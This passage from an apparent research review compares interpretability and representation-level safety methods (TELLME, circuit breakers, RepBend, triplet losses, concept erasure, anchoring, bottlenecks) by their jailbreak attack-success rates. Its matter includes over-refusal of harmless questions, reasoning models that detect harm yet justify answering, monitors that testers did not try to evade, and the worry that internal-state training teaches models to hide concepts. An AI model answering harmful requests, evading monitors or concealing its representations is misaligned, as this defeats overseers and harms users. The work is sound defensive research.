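Chen and colleagues stress that their autoencoder has about 1.09 billion trained parameters, 26 times as many as the 42 million in TELLME. (The exact count matches a skip transcoder of this width; a plain autoencoder would have about 1.07 billion.) The difference in size is weak evidence of which method is more efficient, because an autoencoder has to represent whatever occurs in text, while TELLME only has to sort texts into two or six categories.

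The labels matter more, because TELLME trains on the same categories it is tested on, while the autoencoder trains without any. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a strictly fair comparison is difficult, and they attribute part of TELLME's success to its use of labels to group the data.

The TELLME paper checked whether its own autoencoders were too weak by testing one that Google had trained for Gemma-2-9B on eight billion tokens of text, about a thousand times as many as TELLME used. Google's autoencoder raised nearest-mean accuracy on the multi-risk task from 66.3% to 71.0%, while TELLME raised it to 80.1%. This answers the objection that the autoencoders were undertrained, but TELLME still had the advantage of labels.

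A fairer comparison is with a linear probe on the original model, which uses the same labels and needs only a few thousand weights per category. Its average accuracy was 81.3%, against 86.9% for a probe on the retrained model. This 5.6-point gap probably overstates the benefit of retraining, because the probe on the original Qwen model was badly fitted.

### Clustering and learned codebooks

Clustering also needs no labels. Hierarchical clustering starts with every token's hidden state as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats. With either method, researchers then look at the words in each group and work out what they have in common.

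Hierarchical clustering compares all pairs of states, and 200,000 tokens form 20 billion pairs. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, found that hierarchical clustering needed about 229 gigabytes of memory for that many tokens and failed on larger sets. Their alternative, VQLC, learns a codebook, which is a fixed-length list of a few hundred vectors. It adjusts each hidden state with a small network and replaces the result with the nearest codebook vector. A second network then rebuilds an approximation of the original state from that vector. Training improves both networks and moves each codebook vector towards the average of the states assigned to it. With 500,000 tokens, VQLC took nine minutes and 2.5 gigabytes, compared with seven minutes and 17.5 gigabytes for K-means.

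To check that the groups affect the model's predictions, Yu and colleagues took the hidden state from which the model gives its answer, subtracted the part along its group's average vector and measured the change in the model's confidence. VQLC caused the largest change in six of nine settings. On toxic comments, for example, the change in Llama-2-7B was 0.123 with VQLC, 0.080 with hierarchical clustering and 0.050 with K-means. The advantage was clearest in models that generate text. In RoBERTa, an older model fine-tuned for each task, the three methods were almost equal.

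VQLC also caused larger changes than the strongest single feature of a sparse autoencoder (0.304 against 0.093 on toxic comments). But the codebook was trained on text from that task, while the autoencoder was trained on general text. An autoencoder also spreads the content of a hidden state over many features, so removing one is bound to have less effect.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes CLVQ-VAE, which places the codebook between two layers. It replaces a hidden state from a lower layer with a codebook vector, then uses that vector, together with information from the lower layer, to predict the state several layers higher. The aim is to merge features that successive layers repeat. In an example from film reviews, the method assigned the word "entertainment" to one vector in a negative review and to another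 in a positive one. At least 91% of the words assigned to each of the two vectors came from reviews of the matching kind.

Garg and colleagues also removed the concept of each text's most influential word from the vector for the whole text, and checked whether a probe could still classify the text. CLVQ-VAE lowered accuracy the most in five of twelve settings, and hierarchical clustering did in three. On film reviews, the accuracy of the probe on RoBERTa fell to 5.9%. The task has only two answers, so a probe without any information would get about half of them right. A score of 5.9% therefore means that the information was still in the vector, but the removal had reversed nearly all the old probe's answers. A single-layer codebook had almost the same effect, at 6.3%.

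Garg and colleagues also tested whether people can use the concepts. They showed 14 people a cloud of the words belonging to one concept and asked them to guess whether the model had rated the review as positive or negative. Participants guessed correctly 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with hierarchical clustering, where chance is 50%. The study covered only 19 reviews, but unlike probe accuracy, it tests readability directly.

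### Concept Component Analysis

Liu and colleagues start from their theorem that a hidden state is approximately a weighted mixture of the logarithms of concept probabilities. Concept Component Analysis tries to undo the mixing without labels. Like a sparse autoencoder, it computes a list of numbers z from the hidden state and rebuilds the state from them, but it applies sparsity differently:

L = |h − ĥ|² + α S(g(z)),

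where g is a smooth function that behaves like the exponential for negative values, S penalises large values, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The exponential matters because each number in z should be the logarithm of a probability. A value of 0 then means the concept is certainly present, with probability 1, while −7 means a probability of about 0.001. An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats 0 as absence, which would be backwards here. Liu and colleagues therefore require most probabilities to be small and let their logarithms be large negative numbers. They also rely on sparsity to identify the true concepts, which Locatello and colleagues showed cannot be done from unlabelled data alone. This works only if few concepts are actually present at a time.

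They tested 27 concepts using pairs of texts that differ in only one respect. Classifiers trained on these pairs gave a reference value for each concept. Across several small models, the extracted values had a correlation with the reference values of roughly 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version of their method and 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification datasets with only 4 to 128 training examples, the new method often scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better on nearly all of eight further datasets in which the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for instance through translation or inserted letters.

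### Concepts nobody listed

The main advantage of the unlabelled methods is that they can find concepts no one thought to label. The news articles Yu and colleagues used have only four labels: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Within sports, VQLC separated baseball players such as Jeter from English football clubs such as Arsenal and Everton. It also found separate groups of words about clinical trials and cancer, about networks and telecoms, and about insurgents and militias. Contrastive training on the four labels would reward the model for representing baseball and football reports alike.

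Such groups can also help explain a mistake. The model labelled one article about technology as business, and VQLC assigned it to a group about corporate competition and consumer hardware. A monitor with a single region for business could only have given the same wrong label.

But unlabelled methods don't guarantee that a particular concept, such as privacy violation, will have its own group or feature. A concept may be split over several features or share one with something else. The result can also depend on chance. Garg and colleagues point out that, in earlier research, autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learned different features. Someone also has to inspect and name the groups, and in the film review test people disagreed more often about the groups from hierarchical clustering.

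TELLME has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It reserves a region for every listed concept, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training may not move behaviours outside the training set. Researchers could use a codebook to find candidate concepts and then contrastive training to make the important ones easy to read, but none of these papers tests this combination.

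## What happens to the model's answers when harmful and harmless content are pushed apart?

TELLME rearranges hidden states that the upper layers use, so it can change the model's answers as well as a monitor's readings. Safety researchers were already rearranging hidden states to change answers in 2024. Ordinary refusal training works on the text of the answer, teaching a model to decline harmful requests. It leaves in place the hidden states from which the model could write a harmful answer, and people who get past the refusal can still reach them. The methods in this section change those hidden states. Researchers mainly measure their effect by attack success, the share of harmful requests that still produce a harmful answer when a tester tries to get round the model's safeguards.

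### Circuit breakers and RepBend

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrained models on harmful answers and ordinary conversations together, with the loss

L = c₁ max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) + c₂ |g_new − g_old|.

Here h is the hidden state of a harmful text and g that of an ordinary one, each taken from both the original and the retrained model. The weight c₁ halves during training, while c₂ rises from zero to c₁'s final value. The harmful part of the loss reaches zero once the new hidden state is at right angles to the old one. A space with thousands of dimensions has many such directions, so the loss pushes harmful states away from their original directions without specifying new ones.

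Across ten kinds of test, average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%. Refusals of everyday requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral.

Zou and colleagues also tested monitoring the model without changing it. They fitted a classifier to the original hidden states and stopped the answer whenever it flagged a token, with a threshold that gave about as many false alarms as the circuit breakers. On five tests, a linear probe cut the success rate of attacks on Llama from 32.6% to 9.0%, a small neural network cut it to 6.8%, and circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. Monitoring therefore gave much of the benefit without rearranging the hidden states, although the testers did not know about the probe and did not try to evade it.

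RepBend (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*) replaces the cosine with a distance and adds a term that gathers the harmful states. Its loss has four terms. One keeps the hidden states of safe texts close to their original values, and another rewards distance between the hidden states of harmful texts and their original values. A third makes the hidden states for harmful requests similar to one another, so that the model answers them all in the same way, ideally with a refusal. The fourth, a KL term, preserves the model's predictions on safe texts.

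Training Llama 3 8B to separate harmful and harmless content cut average attack success over eight tests from 34.0% to 3.1%, compared with 8.0% for the published circuit-breaker model. The retrained model answered 84.1% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 85.1%. But the method is sensitive to how its loss terms are weighted, and fine-tuning on harmful data brings the harmful answers back.

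Yousefpour and colleagues also measured the distance between harmful and harmless prompts at every layer. The distance grew after training, especially in the later layers, and they suggest that the original model may have been unable to tell the two apart. But harmful and harmless prompts already form separate clusters in their plot of the original model, which counts against this explanation, and those clusters break up after training. A larger average distance can come from longer or more scattered hidden states, so it is weak evidence that the model has become better at recognising harm.

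### Four properties and one loss

Simko and colleagues list four properties that a safer arrangement should have, and check which loss rewards each.

| Property | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts keep their original hidden states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful texts move away from their original hidden states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful and harmless texts lie apart in the new model | No | No | Yes |
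| Harmful texts lie close to one another in the new model | No | Yes | Yes |

Both older losses compare a text with its own earlier hidden state. They don't directly compare harmful texts with harmless ones, so any gap between the two kinds of text is a by-product.

The triplet defence applies the triplet loss twice. For a harmful text, the positive is the average of the new harmful states and the negative is the text's own original state. For a harmless text, the positive is its own original state and the negative is the harmful average. The full loss also includes a KL term on harmless texts.

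Circuit breakers are a special case of this triplet loss that drops the harmful average from both triplets, measures the distance between a harmful text's old and new states as 1 − cos, and sets the margin to 1. The harmful triplet then becomes max(0, 1 − (1 − cos)), which is max(0, cos).

For RepBend, the margin has to be so large that the loss never reaches zero, and the force between harmful states has to become a pull towards their average. This works because, for n states of length 1, the average cosine between pairs is

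(n m² − 1) / (n − 1),

where m is their average cosine with their mean. One rises exactly when the other does. The proof leaves out RepBend's KL term.

Simko and colleagues compared the defences on Llama 3 8B, using demanding tests that assume access to the model's internals. They made six attempts at each of 41 harmful requests and kept the worst result. Two automatic judges, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, rated the answers. The table also gives scores on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's written answers are true.

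| Llama 3 8B | Attack success, StrongREJECT (%) | Attack success, HarmBench (%) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 100 | 75.4 | 46.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 29 | 90 | 75.4 | 48.2 |
| RepBend | 39 | 73 | 49.1 | 2.1 |
| Triplet | 12 | 66 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
| Triplet with harder examples | 5 | 76 | 74.9 | 44.6 |

In the headline result, 5% of requests (2 of 41) succeeded against the best triplet version, compared with 29% (12 of 41) against circuit breakers, not the original model. By the HarmBench judge, three-quarters of the requests still succeeded. Simko and colleagues think HarmBench's verdict often depends on the opening words, even when the rest of the answer is nonsense. If so, many of these answers begin by complying and then become nonsense.

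The gains were smaller on Mistral 7B. Attack success was 34% for the triplet defence and 41% for circuit breakers when scored with StrongREJECT, but 98% and 85% when scored with HarmBench.

The triplet defence barely affected general ability, but RepBend lost 26 points on GSM8K. In one failed answer, to a question about counting insects in a garden, the model starts the right calculation and then produces meaningless fragments. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported a much smaller drop, from 67.1 to 65.9 on average over eight benchmarks including GSM8K. A 26-point loss on GSM8K alone would lower that average by more than three points. Simko and colleagues tested the published RepBend model, which may not be the one that produced the original figures. The Mistral version of RepBend lost no points on GSM8K.

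The third property in the list, distance between harmful and harmless texts, contributed little when Simko and colleagues removed parts of their loss and repeated the test. Attacks on a version close to circuit breakers succeeded 22% of the time, according to the StrongREJECT judge. Gathering the harmful states lowered this to 7%. Also pushing harmless texts away from harmful ones raised it to 12%, or five successes instead of three. In another class of test, the same addition lowered the rate from 1.4% to zero. These differences are too small to show that separation helps or hurts, whereas gathering the harmful states had a visible effect.

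### TELLME without a stated preference

All three of these methods treat harmful and harmless texts differently. Chen and colleagues instead trained TELLME with a contrastive loss that treats both groups the same, using the 8,000 safe and 8,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from their monitoring experiments. They kept the distance term on ordinary conversations and dropped the KL term.

Safety is the share of safe answers to harmful requests from BeaverTails and SaladBench, as judged by a classifier from Alibaba. Over-refusal is how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Ability is the average score on GSM8K, MMLU and AGIEval.

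| Model | Safe answers, BeaverTails (%) | Safe answers, SaladBench (%) | Refusals of harmless questions (%) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 → 95.5 | 94.2 → 96.6 | 6.4 → 18.0 | 67.1 → 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.1 → 98.7 | 94.6 → 98.3 | 16.0 → 23.2 | 70.6 → 71.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 84.3 → 96.2 | 76.5 → 88.3 | 14.4 → 9.2 | 51.6 → 49.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.0 → 99.1 | 97.6 → 98.1 | 20.4 → 14.0 | 66.8 → 66.7 |

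Every model became safer, but Llama refused almost three times as many harmless questions as before. Qwen also refused more, while Mistral and Gemma refused fewer. Chen and colleagues call the effect on harmless questions controllable, which is too favourable a description of the Llama result.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to write refusals. On Llama, this gave nearly the same safety (95.0% on BeaverTails) and nearly as many needless refusals (16.4%), but ability fell further, to 60.3. On Qwen, the fine-tuning lowered the share of safe answers from 92.1% to 58.4%. They suspect that it disrupted Qwen's existing safety training. The drop may also mean that the baseline was poorly tuned, so the Llama comparison is more informative.

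Replacing InfoNCE with NT-Xent, which gives each anchor more negatives, raised the safety scores by another 2.7 points on average.

### Larger models

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. The Qwen3-VL models also accept images, and their training used pairs that combine images and text. Text safety is the average of the BeaverTails and SaladBench scores, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

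| Model | Text safety (%) | Image-and-text safety (%) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5 → 97.2 | – | 57.1 → 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.8 → 97.8 | – | 65.0 → 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.0 → 99.1 | – | 69.6 → 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.9 → 98.5 | – | 71.8 → 71.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.7 → 96.9 | 67.3 → 69.3 | 64.5 → 64.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96.7 → 99.4 | 66.3 → 72.2 | 70.7 → 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95.2 → 98.3 | 65.3 → 71.0 | 74.4 → 74.2 |
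| Qwen3-VL-235B | 94.7 → 98.9 | 70.8 → 76.6 | 77.6 → 77.1 |

In the largest model, the share of unsafe answers to text fell from 5.3% to 1.1%, with almost no loss of ability. There is only weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' view that the gains grow with model size. The text gains in the Qwen2.5 family are 3.7, 3.0, 4.1 and 2.6 points, with no trend, and the image-and-text gain jumps between 8 and 30 billion parameters but stays flat after that.

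The image-and-text figure averages three benchmarks with different scoring rules. VLSBench counts every refusal or warning as safe, and scores on it rose by 6 to 14 points. MSSBench includes harmless questions and deducts points for refusing them, and scores on it changed by −0.5, +0.1, −1.2 and +0.8 points. This pattern would appear if the models had become more likely to refuse all questions, because the points gained on MSSBench by refusing harmful questions would offset those lost by refusing harmless ones. Alternatively, the MSSBench questions may have been too unlike the training pairs for the training to affect the answers. Refusal rates on harmless text questions would help distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report them only for the four smaller models in the previous table.

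### Why would separation alone make answers safer?

InfoNCE treats the two groups alike, so swapping the labels "safe" and "harmful" on all 16,000 pairs would not change the loss. The preference for safe answers must therefore come from the original model, the training texts or the retain loss.

Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to greater transparency. They argue that more compact and better separated concepts reduce the upper limit on classification error in the theorem of Chuang and colleagues, so the model generalises better. But that theorem concerns how often a classifier confuses safe content with harmful content, and a model could tell the two apart perfectly and still write the harmful answer. The explanation also has to assume that the model already tends to refuse what it recognises as harmful.

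That step is plausible, because all the models had been through instruction tuning and gave safe answers to at least 76% of the harmful requests before TELLME. Separation would then make harm easier for the upper layers to recognise, and the model would refuse as it had already learned to. This could also explain why needless refusals went up in some models and down in others, since a sharper boundary can put an alarming but harmless question on either side. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation by training a model that had never learned to refuse, which separation should not make safer.

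Another explanation comes from the training texts. Some of the "safe" examples are refusals, such as the one containing the word "violence" that Chen and colleagues compared with a harmful answer. Training therefore groups refusals with ordinary helpful answers and pushes harmful answers away from both. This separation alone does not determine which group the model favours, but the retain loss might. It keeps the hidden states of ordinary, harmless conversations close to their original values, so the safe group can hardly move and most of the movement has to come from the harmful group. The upper layers would then receive unfamiliar hidden states whenever the model began a harmful answer, much as with circuit breakers.

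Llama's safety rate stayed between 94.9% and 96.0% as the weight on the retain loss varied from 0.01 to 0.5. This counts slightly against the explanation, since a lower weight should weaken the effect. No safety rate is available for a weight of zero, and nobody has compared how far the harmful and harmless groups moved.

TELLME might also have damaged the model's ability to write about harmful subjects. An automatic judge may rate a garbled answer as safe, and RepBend shows that training of this kind can produce garbled answers. The stable ability scores rule out general damage but not damage confined to harmful topics, which those benchmarks hardly cover. Chen and colleagues print a few sample answers but do not count how many of the safe answers were clear refusals, so this possibility is also untested.

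A general reluctance to answer can explain at most part of the improvement in safety. It fits the results for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral became much safer while refusing fewer harmless questions.

### Safety margins and reasoning margins

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer often detect that a request is harmful but still give an unsafe answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the written reasoning of several such models on harmful requests. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, the reasoning identified the risk early on but then justified answering anyway, most often on the grounds that including a warning would be enough. Separating harmful requests more clearly would not obviously help in these cases, because the error comes after the model has detected the harm.

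Mao and colleagues therefore trained models on corrected reasoning. One version of their method, SafR, rewrites the steps where the reasoning goes wrong. The other, SafB, keeps the original reasoning and adds a self-check at the end. They compared both with SafeChain, an earlier method that trains on examples of safe reasoning. All three methods train on text, and none has a loss term for hidden states.

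They then looked at Qwen3-32B's hidden states for prompts that raise safety issues and prompts that call for reasoning. They reduced the states to their main directions of variation and drew a flat boundary between the two groups. A group's margin is the distance from its mean to that boundary. The table shows how training changed each margin, alongside the average share of harmful answers on five safety tests and the average score on four reasoning tests.

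| Qwen3-32B | Change in safety margin | Change in reasoning margin | Harmful answers (%) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 39.8 | 85.8 |
| SafR | +4.99 | −0.68 | 6.1 | 84.9 |
| SafB | +3.96 | −1.77 | 9.9 | 83.6 |
| SafeChain | +0.38 | −5.26 | 38.8 | 77.2 |

In all three cases the safety margin grew and the reasoning margin shrank, but not in a fixed proportion. SafeChain gained the least safety margin and lost the most reasoning margin, while SafR gained the most and lost the least. The test scores follow the same order. How much a safety method harms reasoning therefore seems to depend more on how it trains the model than on how much safety it adds.

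These margins compare safety prompts with reasoning prompts, whereas TELLME trains a separation between harmful and safe question-and-answer pairs. They are also raw distances in a reduced space, so they would grow if the hidden-state vectors merely became longer.

With only three methods, the agreement between margins and test scores could easily be a coincidence. Mao and colleagues also tested SafeKey, which cut harmful answers to 9.6% but lowered the reasoning score to 75.0, but they do not report its margins. If margins predict the model's behaviour, SafeKey's safety margin should rise a lot, and its reasoning margin should fall at least as much as SafeChain's.

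## Can the data or the architecture give each concept its own place?

TELLME and the safety methods retrain a finished model with a loss that compares labelled groups of texts. Researchers have tried at least four ways to get readable concepts without that comparison: rewriting the training texts, choosing a concept's direction before training starts, building named units into the model, and making the model predict more than the next token.

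### Naming the concept before answering

*Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, introduces a method for rewriting the data called COCA, short for concept concentration. In each rewritten example, a tagged stretch of reasoning before the response identifies the concept behind the request and whether it is harmful. This prepares the model for an edit meant to erase harmful concepts from its hidden states. Yang and colleagues argue that a clean erasure is possible when concepts are arranged linearly, but not in general.

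Let v be a hidden state, Z a label that is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones, and r an edit. A good edit removes information about Z from v but otherwise changes v as little as possible, as measured by the average of |r(v) − v|².

In the linear case, removing Z means that r(v) and Z have zero covariance. Yang and colleagues call this independence, but it is a much weaker condition, since it only requires harmful and harmless texts to have the same mean hidden state. It is still enough to defeat a linear probe, which can then do no better in training than a constant guess. *MUtE* (2026) uses the term linear guardedness for this protection and names LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, as the best current method for it. For a concept with two values, LEACE computes

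r(v) = v − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(v − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the two concept means, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the hidden states together.

The slanted example from the start of this report shows how little the edit has to change. Concept A had examples at (5, 4) and (−3, −4), and concept B at (7, 4) and (−1, −4). The formula moves both A points right by 1 and both B points left by 1. Each concept then has one example at (6, 4) and one at (−2, −4), so the two can't be told apart. Overwriting the first number with its average would also erase the concept, but it would move each point by 3 or 5.

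Linear erasure works here because the concept appears as a difference between the means. Suppose instead that the harmful texts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so linear erasure changes nothing, but multiplying the two coordinates still sorts the texts without error, giving 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones.

For such cases Yang and colleagues require full independence, so that no reader of any kind can recover Z from r(v). They conclude that the edit with the smallest change then replaces every hidden state with the same vector, which would destroy the model's abilities along with the harmful concept. The conclusion depends on the expansion

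E|r(v) − v|² = E|r(v) − μ|² + E|v − μ|² − 2E[(r(v) − μ) · (v − μ)].

If the last term were zero, the best choice would be r(v) = μ for every text. The proof drops that term, but it need not be zero, because r(v) can be independent of Z and still depend on everything else in v. In the example, an edit can keep the first number and set the second to zero. Harmful and harmless texts then both lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the edit removes all information about Z. Its average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the constant vector, so the theorem does not hold in general.

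*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives a condition for clean erasure that does not require linearity. If the edited state is independent of the concept, and the original can be rebuilt exactly from the edited state and the concept, then the edit has kept all the information that is not about the concept. The example meets this condition, because the second number equals the first for harmful texts and minus the first for harmless ones.

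*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes erasure as a balance between removing information about a concept Z and keeping information about the original hidden state v. After perfect erasure, the edited state can hold at most H(v | Z) bits about v, which is the uncertainty about v that remains once Z is known. If nearly all violent texts are also angry, erasing violence will also remove most of the information about anger. Avitan (2026), in *MANCE*, gives such correlations as the reason erasure is difficult. Avitan's method repeatedly adjusts the hidden states using a classifier that predicts the concept, and it restricts the adjustments to the part of the space where natural hidden states lie. Across 119 settings, including 13 language models, this preserved other information better than unrestricted adjustments did. Non-linear erasure is difficult and imperfect in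 practice, and *MUtE* still lists it as an open challenge, but it isn't impossible.

COCA's remedy makes sense even without the theorem. Linear erasure takes little compute and is well understood, so it would help if training arranged harmful content so that linear erasure could remove it. Written reasoning could plausibly do this. To write a concept's name, a model has to make the concept linearly readable near the output, as it does with anything that affects the next word, and later positions can then draw on the written name.

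Yang and colleagues tested COCA on four models, together with several kinds of intervention. It significantly reduced the success of jailbreaks, both those like the training examples and those of other kinds, and the models stayed strong on mathematics and code. Yang and colleagues would expect this drop if harmful concepts had become easier to erase, but a model that has learned to assess requests in writing may refuse more often for that reason alone, whatever its hidden states look like. Mao and colleagues also found that a model can name the risk in its reasoning and then justify answering anyway.

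If hidden states were truly independent of whether a request is harmful, the model's decision to refuse would be too, because it is computed from them. A safe model has to recognise harm without acting on it, which it could not do if that information were erased.

### Choosing the direction in advance

COCA lets training find a convenient place for the concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) choose the place themselves in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. They argue that networks lose flexibility early in training, so a concept is easier to position at the start than to move afterwards. They also expect that only a small share of what a large model represents matters for safety, which would leave the rest of the space free. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a plain account of the work, adds that researchers who search a trained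 model and suppress some features for the Golden Gate Bridge can't be sure they have found them all.

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the idea on autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then rebuild it. Besides the error in rebuilding the input, training involves three main ingredients:

- **Unit sphere.** The network divides every hidden state by its length, so only the direction carries information.
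- **Separation.** The loss includes the average of cos¹⁰⁰ over all pairs of states in a batch. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37 and a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes about 0.00003, so the term spreads out near-duplicates and ignores everything else. It does not use labels.
- **Anchoring.** Each labelled example of the concept adds 1 − z · v to the loss, where z is its hidden state and v is the chosen direction. This is zero when the state points exactly along v.

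A variant of the anchoring term handles concepts that don't fit on one direction, such as hue, by penalising the squares of all coordinates outside a chosen group. Anchoring needs no labelled negatives because it compares each example with a fixed direction, whereas a contrastive loss compares examples with each other.

The inputs were colours, each a mixture of red, green and blue, and the hidden states had four or five numbers. Fraser and Wielopolski anchored red to the first axis with about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064, or 0.09%. They made the labels noisy to imitate those that people could realistically provide for an abstract concept.

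They then removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of a hidden state along v while the network is running, and is reversible. Weight ablation permanently sets to zero the weights that write to and read from the first axis. The geometry predicts the damage in both cases. Suppression leaves nothing of pure red's hidden state, and if the network then outputs a middle grey, the average squared error is 1/4. After ablation, the network should output a roughly random colour, with an expected error of 1/3.

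| Network | Edit | Error for red | Error for cyan | Error for five other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring only | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchoring only | Weight ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Anchoring and repulsion | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchoring and repulsion | Weight ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With anchoring alone, ablation also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, because the network was free to put cyan on the negative half of the red axis. (The printed formula for suppression would damage cyan too, but the plots show the negative half intact, so the experiments probably subtracted only positive components.) Fraser and Wielopolski solved this by adding terms that push all examples, labelled or unlabelled, off the red axis. These terms are strong early in training to clear the axis, then weaken as anchoring moves red into the empty space.

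The results for red match the predictions well, but they come from the most selective of several good networks, after 60 training runs for each design. Fraser and Wielopolski scored selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red explained its error, where 1 is perfect. Over all 60 runs, suppression with anchoring alone averaged 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02). Ablation with repulsion averaged 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15), so removal was much less reliable in some runs. They also warn that ablation may leave traces that help someone recover the removed concept.

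The project has since anchored red in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer had hidden states of 64 numbers and learned equations such as "red + blue = purple" over 216 colours. Each label applied to a whole equation, and about 0.12% of the training lines had labels. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of that of a model without anchoring, but anchoring alone moved the other colours towards red's direction, so a repulsion term was again necessary. The loss also acted on every position in an equation, so even the plus and equals signs pointed towards red. Concentrating the loss on the positions already closest to the anchor largely corrected this.

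That test covered only where red ended up, not whether removing it worked. In the autoencoder, everything passes through four or five numbers, so there is no way around the anchored axis. A transformer can carry information past an edited layer or fetch it again from an earlier token, and Fraser and Wielopolski list this as an open question. The project plan, *SCA2*, includes a test of whether suppression can stop a model from completing an equation but leave it able to judge whether a completed one is true. This is close to the separation between recognising harm and acting on it that erasure can't provide. Tests on natural language are to follow, with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as the leading candidate.

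One objection to anchoring is that training on a model's internal states could teach it to hide what it represents. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* replies that anchoring doesn't penalise representing red, but only encourages the model to do so in a particular place. That is fair for the attracting terms, but the repelling terms push examples, including red ones, away from the reserved direction. The loss also doesn't prevent a large model from representing the concept a second time elsewhere, which would bring back the problem of the Golden Gate Bridge.

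### Passing the computation through named units

An architecture can rule out some of these detours. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, computes a score for each concept on a list and predicts the answer from those scores alone. Training it requires concept labels as well as answers. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that such models often lose accuracy because they cannot use information outside the list to predict the answer, so some later designs add an unlabelled channel for that information. Another problem is leakage, where a unit named for one concept also carries other information.

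Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, insert a bottleneck into a trained model without concept labels. They run a short text for each concept, such as its name or definition, through the model's early layers and scale the resulting vector to length 1. These vectors are the rows of a matrix M. For a hidden state v, the product Mv lists how far v extends along each concept. The pseudo-inverse M⁺ turns this list back into a hidden state, so the later layers receive M⁺Mv.

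Turning down one concept means lowering its score in the list before converting the list back to a hidden state. If no concept vector is a mixture of the others, the new hidden state has exactly the edited scores, so only that concept's score changes. But if two concept vectors are nearly parallel, changing one score without the other requires a large change to the hidden state.

Bidusa and Markovitch used 100 concepts in a model whose hidden states have 384 numbers, so the conversion discards at least 284 dimensions of every state. They make up for this with a short training phase, which they call welding. The later layers learn to reproduce the original model's hidden states at each stage, while the early layers stay frozen so that the concept scores keep their meaning. Welding took 15 passes over the training text, or about five and a half hours on one graphics processor.

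An algorithm chooses the concepts by searching the category tree of English Wikipedia. It moves from a category to its subcategories when sample texts vary more along a subcategory's vector than along its parent's. The table below shows accuracy with a single concept layer and concepts chosen using general text. The tasks were classifying news by topic (AG News), reviews as positive or negative (Yelp) and encyclopaedia entries by type (DBpedia).

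| | AG News | Yelp | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.63% | 90.78% | 98.25% |
| Concept layer, new classifier | 91.78% | 90.44% | 98.39% |
| Concept layer, original classifier | 90.91% | 87.66% | 98.06% |
| Same answer as the original, new classifier | 95.57% | 94.28% | 98.86% |

Accuracy hardly changes if the classifier on top is trained to work with the new model. With the old classifier, accuracy on Yelp falls by three points. Choosing the concepts to suit each task reduces that loss to 1.3 points.

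However, the accuracy figures do not test whether the dimensions match their concept names. M⁺M keeps whatever part of a hidden state lies in the space that the concept vectors span, so any other 100 vectors spanning the same space would give the same computation. The results show that 100 well-chosen dimensions are enough for these three tasks. Only edits to the scores could show whether the model treats one of those dimensions as "politics", and Bidusa and Markovitch offer only a short proof of concept for such edits. The model is also small, with six layers, and it classifies texts but does not write them.

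The largest language model with a concept bottleneck appears to be Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Most language models write one token after another. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can work on a block of them at once. The bottleneck is between the last layer and the output, and it rewrites the final hidden state as

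h = k + u + ε,

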